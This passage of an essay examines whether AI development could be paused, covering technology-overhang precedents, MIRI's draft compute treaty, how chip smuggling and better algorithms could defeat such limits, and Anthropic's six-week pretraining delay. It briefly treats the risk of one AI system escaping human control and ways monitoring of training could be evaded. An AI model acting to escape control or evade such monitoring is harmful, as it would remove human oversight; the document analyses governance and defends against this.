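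The possible size of the jump depends on how fast chips improve. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every N years, after a pause of T years the same budget buys 2^(T/N) times as much. With a doubling every two years, a five-year pause would give developers 5.7 times the computing power. If weaker demand for chips lengthened the doubling time to four years, they would get only 2.4 times as much. For comparison, outside estimates suggest OpenAI used roughly 70 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The overhang would be larger if companies also stockpiled chips or kept finding better algorithms during the pause.

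In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for precedents and summarized his answer as "No". He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries, most of which track cost and production, and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

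To count as overhang, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause, then unusually fast growth back to the old trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the catch-up had to come from better inputs.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 someone put one in a record-breaking car, and the record rose very quickly for two years, but it never quite got back to the old trend before stalling again. Heninger points out that few people put serious money into fast cars, and that someone would probably have tried a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

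The graph for fiber-optic cables had the right shape, but progress stalled for technical reasons rather than because of restraint. The fourth generation needed three technical changes at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. Heninger couldn't find comparable alcohol prices from before and after Prohibition, but a sudden price drop seems unlikely because Americans drank less after repeal than they had before the ban.

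A search of several hundred graphs sounds thorough, but most technologies can't show an overhang because nobody ever paused them. The number that matters is how many were stopped by outside events while their inputs kept improving, and Heninger doesn't count these. If there were n such cases and none led to an overhang, the highest underlying rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is

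1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Finding no overhang in 135 relevant cases would put the 95 percent upper bound on its rate at about 2 percent. With five cases, which is probably closer to the true number, the bound is 45 percent. The search is therefore decent evidence that overhang isn't automatic, but it can't show that overhang is rare.

Readers proposed another candidate, the naval treaties that limited warships between the world wars. The United States built aircraft carriers very rapidly after those limits lapsed. Heninger checked the tonnage of several navies and found something like an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but a naval specialist then convinced him the data were unreliable. Heninger also thought navies had grown because of the international situation, including the war the United States was fighting.

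The nuclear test moratorium is a better candidate. The world's nuclear powers carried out 116 tests in 1958 and, after the moratorium collapsed, 178 in 1962, more than in any other year. Weapons designers had kept working during the moratorium and had new designs ready to test. Geoengineering research also surged after Crutzen's essay, and researchers could use climate models that others had been improving for decades. Neither case strictly meets Heninger's rule, because the numbers of tests and papers measure activity rather than capability, but both show that a field can speed up abruptly when restraint ends.

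Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang might be uncommon. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. When the moratorium on gene splicing ended, for example, strict guidelines replaced it. Investors also take a ban as a sign that the technology isn't the next big thing and move their money elsewhere, while students choose other careers. Because AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips, a pause in AI would also slow progress in chips.

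The claim that bans tend to become permanent is a little too strong. Heninger's own footnote cites economist Zach Freitas-Groff's study of policies that American states adopted by narrow referendum votes. Only about 40 percent of those policies were still in force after a few decades, though that share then held steady for the rest of the century.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) lists overhang among the ways restraint could do harm, but strongly supports building the ability to slow down. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

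### Reactors and supersonic flight return

The United States is now undoing two of the longest cases of restraint in the table, and neither technology has jumped ahead so far.

Reactor building first resumed because Congress offered loan guarantees and tax credits in 2005. The two new reactors at Vogtle took about a decade to build and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and utilities were slow to order more.

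Demand from data centers has since changed the economics. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. The orders gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission 18 months to decide on applications for new reactors, and set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. That July, the commission cleared the way for Palisades, a Michigan plant that had closed in 2022, to operate again. In March 2026 it approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming.

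European countries are moving less uniformly on nuclear power. Italy's government approved a bill in 2025 that would allow new reactors, although voters have rejected nuclear power twice. In Germany, the owners of the closed Gundremmingen plant blew up its cooling towers that October.

The United States banned supersonic flight over land in 1973, however quiet the plane. The ban came under pressure because the start-up Boom Supersonic found a way to avoid the noise. In January 2025 its test aircraft broke the sound barrier over California without an audible boom on the ground. At the right speed and altitude, the warmer air below the plane bends the shock wave back upward before it reaches the ground.

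Trump's June 2025 order gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the speed limit and two years to finish new noise standards. No company had a supersonic airliner ready to sell, because none had been in service since Concorde retired in 2003. Boom still has to build a full-sized plane and show that airlines can make money from it.

Reactors came back because they had become more valuable, and supersonic flight came back because a quieter way of flying weakened the reason for the ban. In both cases one government could reverse its policy by itself. A president can order an agency to rewrite its rules, but would find it much harder to bring back CFCs, which nearly every country has promised by treaty not to make.

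### Would a halted AI field start again?

Two essays from November 2026 disagree about how hard it would be to restart AI after a pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of AI staying stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters believe, she argues, people won't forget about it. She also sees no reason to think people today are much better at making decisions than people later will be.

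wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, expects a pause to dry up funding and turn into another AI winter. On this view, only two forces drive AI forward. Chips improve steadily over the long run, while investment drives progress in the short run and depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break that momentum, and investors frighten easily. Only the slow improvement in chips would then remain. The blogger considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and so wants to go ahead now.

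Both could be right, since a field can be hard to restart and still restart within a generation. The earlier AI winters support Grace. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s and recovered both times, although the cause was disappointment with the technology, not a ban. American reactors are the best case for wolajacy, because the industry lost its experienced builders and needed 35 years and large subsidies to begin again. Gene splicing recovered easily after seven months, when the scientists were all still in their laboratories. A six-month pause would probably put far less at risk than a ten-year one.

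Heninger and wolajacy describe almost the same mechanism, in which money and talent leave a field that governments have halted. Heninger is reassured because this makes a sudden jump in progress after the halt less likely, while wolajacy is alarmed that the field becomes less likely to recover at all. An opponent of a pause can worry about both outcomes, but the more investment a pause drives away, the smaller the jump afterwards should be.

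The design of the pause would also affect the outcome. Under Hendrycks's proposal, as Constantin describes it, companies could keep selling access to their existing models and developing specialized ones, such as systems that predict protein shapes. They would still have revenue and could keep many of their researchers, which would make it easier to start again, but they would also have money to lobby for an early end to the pause.

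## How closely does AI resemble the cases?

Whether gene splicing or nuclear power is a useful precedent for AI depends on what allowed people to hold back. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, links past restraint by single actors to three features: a long development period with nothing profitable along the way, one institution in charge, and public aversion. Korzekwa, in an essay for AI Impacts, suggests three more: a field young enough for a taboo on research, activity that outsiders can easily see, and harm that grows with the number of units built, so partial compliance still helps.

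Maas's pessimistic assessment of AI dates from August 2022, before ChatGPT. Korzekwa wrote in 2023 and left much of the question open. There is now enough evidence to rate AI on all six.

### A checklist of six features

| Feature | A case that had it | AI in 2025 and 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long road with no profitable steps | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Companies sell each model while they train the next | Absent |
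| One institution in charge | Strategic Computing Initiative | Several American companies are within a few months of each other, and Chinese ones are 6 to 12 months behind | Absent |
| Public aversion | Nuclear power in Italy | Many people worry about AI, and many use it | Partly present |
| Field young enough for a taboo | Geoengineering before 2006 | Many researchers have built careers on it, though some want a slower pace | Mostly absent |
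| Activity that is easy to see | Nuclear power plants | Outsiders can see the data centers but not what the chips are doing | Partly present |
| Harm that grows with the number of units | CFCs | Probably true of fraud and hacking, but a single uncontrolled system could cause the worst outcome | Absent for the worst harms |

No single institution could end AI research the way DARPA ended Strategic Computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

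Public aversion is harder to judge. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Yet hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI, who had no part in the Mechanize essay, expects this dependence to make restraint harder over time, although job losses could turn people against AI. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite Fukushima and the Tuskegee study. No comparable event involving AI is as widely remembered.

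Korzekwa doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work in a field where so many people have already invested their careers. There is some sign of a norm forming anyway. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now has 1,386 signatures, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If the number is 10,000, the signers could make up as much as 14 percent of that group, though some of them surely do other work. But they asked for tools for slowing down, which is much less than refusing to do the research.

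Nobody can build a nuclear plant in secret, but Korzekwa points out that a data center training an AI may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Engineers are working on ways for inspectors to tell the difference from the chips themselves, but according to Peter Barnett these are still little more than prototypes.

The last feature matters because it makes an agreement worth having even if not everyone complies. If a treaty closes nine tenths of the world's CFC factories, it prevents about nine tenths of the new damage to the ozone layer. But if the danger is one AI system that escapes human control, stopping nine developers out of ten leaves the tenth free to build it. Korzekwa therefore concludes that rules as effective as those on nuclear power might not be enough. Partial compliance would at least delay such a system, perhaps by the couple of years that Scher and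 colleagues expect from a halt in the two leading countries.

So AI has none of the six features in full. I think this is less damaging to the case for a pause than it sounds, because CFCs would also have scored poorly. Companies sold them profitably for decades, no single institution controlled them, and the chemistry was too far developed for a taboo to stop it. Governments phased them out anyway. It helped that the harm grew with production and that scientists could measure the gases in the air. The features also come mostly from cases where people held back, so selection bias affects them too. The checklist is more useful for choosing between precedents. For instance, it suggests that the geoengineering taboo is a poor guide to AI, and that the CFC treaty is a better guide to AI's ordinary harms than to loss of control.

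### Scarce chips

A government that wanted to restrain AI would probably start with the hardware. Korzekwa expected the nuclear cases to apply better to AI if powerful systems needed large facilities and easily tracked equipment, and so far they do. Carlsmith points out that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the machines that print the circuits. Only a few suppliers make the special memory these chips need. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a country that lost access couldn't quickly build its own supply.

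Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of these chips. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this. It measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations and sets two limits:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Anyone may do it without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

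To enforce the limits, the treaty's members would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every large group into monitored data centers. Outside these centers, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the lower limit in about a week but would need about two years of continuous running to reach the upper one, so a cheater with a hidden cluster of the permitted size couldn't do much quickly.

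DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the treaty's upper limit would allow. People could keep using such models under the treaty, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

The treaty concentrates on training because running a finished model takes little hardware. A frontier model can run on a single cluster of a few chips, and the files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves copies of the model on many machines. International inspectors could account for the uranium from South Africa's dismantled warheads, but a country that deleted a dangerous model would have no way to prove it, a problem that Peter Barnett describes as unsolved.

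Control over chips also has gaps. Smugglers already move them, and the number in smaller countries is growing fast. Most of the world's AI chips are still in a few large data centers, mainly in the United States, but Peter Barnett stresses that the danger depends on the absolute number of untracked chips. One percent of a very large stock could be enough for a secret training run.

### Better algorithms

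Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This weakens any limit on hardware, because chips outside the limit can be used to train more capable models every year.

Suppose the leading developer pauses, and a smaller one with a share s of its computing power keeps improving its algorithms. If the requirement halves every h months, the smaller developer catches up after

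h × log2(1/s) months

With a tenth of the leader's computing power and a halving time of 8 months, that comes to a little over two years. With a hundredth, it comes to about four and a half. Peter Barnett cites estimates from a threefold to a sixtyfold improvement each year. Threefold is close to Carlsmith's central figure, while sixtyfold would change the picture completely:

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | Catch-up time with 1% |
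|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| Requirement halves every 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Requirement halves every 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| Requirement falls sixtyfold a year | 7 months | 13 months |

These figures assume that the smaller developer starts with the leader's methods and improves them at the historical pace. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it, with fewer chips for experiments. But AI systems that do research themselves could speed progress up.

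At a threefold improvement each year, the members would have to lower the 16-chip limit to a single chip after about two and a half years to keep the same level of protection. At a sixtyfold improvement each year, they would have to do so after about eight months. After that, they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it is possible.

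Nuclear weapon design has not improved nearly as fast as AI. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and decades of design work reduced the amount needed only to a few kilograms. If that amount had fallen threefold each year, the rate AI researchers have achieved, a tenth of a gram would have been enough by 1955. Inspectors who account for plutonium by the kilogram could hardly have tracked such small amounts.

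MIRI proposes banning the research as well. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but see no alternative, since better algorithms could keep improving capabilities even if chips were limited. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Members would check on each other by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and watching for top scientists who disappear into secret programs. That might work while there are few such scientists, but if AI can do the research, a secret program won't need many of them.

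Carlsmith is more doubtful about the research ban. A government can probably enforce one at home, as governments already do for some weapons research. But it would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself to be confident that no foreign government is running a secret project. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but that algorithms are a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades.

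Peter Barnett classifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover:

| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Subversion of chip monitoring, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement |
| With difficulty | Untracked existing chips, a wider chip industry, training spread over many small sites, failed research restrictions, society's dependence on AI, a less favorable balance of power |
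| Almost impossible | Better algorithms, new approaches that need less computing power, and the creation, release or independent spread of dangerous models |

Most of the developments that governments could reverse are political, while those they could hardly reverse are knowledge or software. Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips now, before they decide whether to stop anything. He also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the two papers aren't independent assessments, and both come from an institute that wants a halt. But Carlsmith, who works for a company that is building frontier AI, gives much the same account of chips and algorithms.

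### Is comparison a sound method?

Two reviews have examined what people can learn about AI from older technologies. Hatz searched academic databases and the web, and reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI governance. The works agree on many differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and there is no shared sense of danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Even the comparison between chips and uranium is imperfect, because chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect.

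Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, since most of the works don't simply copy a nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others use nuclear history as a warning. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concludes that AI developers can't count on secrecy to gain time for safety work. Others use it to open discussion of bold ideas, since even the Baruch Plan got a serious hearing.

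This is a reasonable defense, but Hatz's selection rules favor it. The review leaves out works that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI. A work arguing only that the analogy is useless would probably not be among the 43. Using history to make an idea discussable also doesn't make the idea more likely to work, and the Baruch Plan still failed. One of the reviewed works, Grace's 2015 study of Leo Szilárd, weakens a case from her own later list of possible methods, because it found that his campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success.

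*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND study, compares four technologies. The first four columns below follow its table. Vermeer gives AI no column because the term covers too many different systems, so I added the last column myself, for frontier AI only.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
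| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to compete | Yes | Less and less | No | No | Yes |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, the chips |

The "No" for military uses of genetic engineering describes how people saw the technology at the time of the Asilomar conference. That view was already out of date in the Soviet Union, where Biopreparat used gene splicing to develop weapons.

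On these four questions, frontier AI currently matches nuclear technology. But if algorithms keep improving until a dangerous model needs only ordinary computers, newcomers will be able to compete and governments will have nothing physical to control. AI would then match encryption, where American export controls collapsed. For this reason, Vermeer warns against relying on control of software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). I find this the most useful result of either review, because it means the best precedent for AI depends on when governments act.

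Vermeer also compares two moratoriums in biology. The one on gene splicing involved few researchers, who agreed there was a risk. When scientists called in 2019 for a moratorium on editing heritable genes, more people and more money were involved, the dispute was partly about ethics, and many leading researchers objected. AI looks more like the second case. Vermeer thinks a moratorium will probably fail without agreement about the risks, and notes that many signers of the 2023 pause letter ignored it. Agreement about the risks has grown since then, at least among AI company employees, but there is still no agreement on stopping.

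### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has held back slightly by postponing its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei announced the delay on November 30, 2026, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reprints in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, it will last at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

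Nobody would have predicted this from the checklist, since AI scores badly on it. But some of the features work differently over six weeks than over decades. Maas treats profitable steps along the way as an obstacle to restraint, and in the long run they surely are. In the short run, though, Anthropic could wait because it had other models to sell. Investors don't seem to have minded. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Anthropic also didn't need anyone else's consent, because it was pausing only its own training runs, which it fully controls. It has no control over its rivals' runs.

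Nothing in the announcement suggests that public aversion played a part, though a norm inside the field may have. In the same essay, Amodei describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, which supposedly makes other companies more interested in it. If that is right, competition for staff could partly substitute for a taboo in a field too old to have one. But this is Amodei's own account of his company's good influence, and it is too early to know whether anyone will copy the delay.

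The delay also confirms how little outsiders can see, since the public learned about it from the company. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. They may be able to verify the delay, but a rival government would have to take their word for it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is so low because researchers at Anthropic and other companies can keep improving their algorithms during the delay.

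In the same model, Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on better models would slow AI more than a single six-week pause in training. If Anthropic kept to this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

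Even so, the effect is modest, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants in law would delay it by 126. They use the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, and all these figures are very uncertain. But 126 days is about a third of a year, well short of the year or two that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had hoped slowing down might gain.

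Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland's group would also prefer a full stop, followed by negotiations with China. Short of that, it favors a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research, since even research on algorithms needs chips for experiments.
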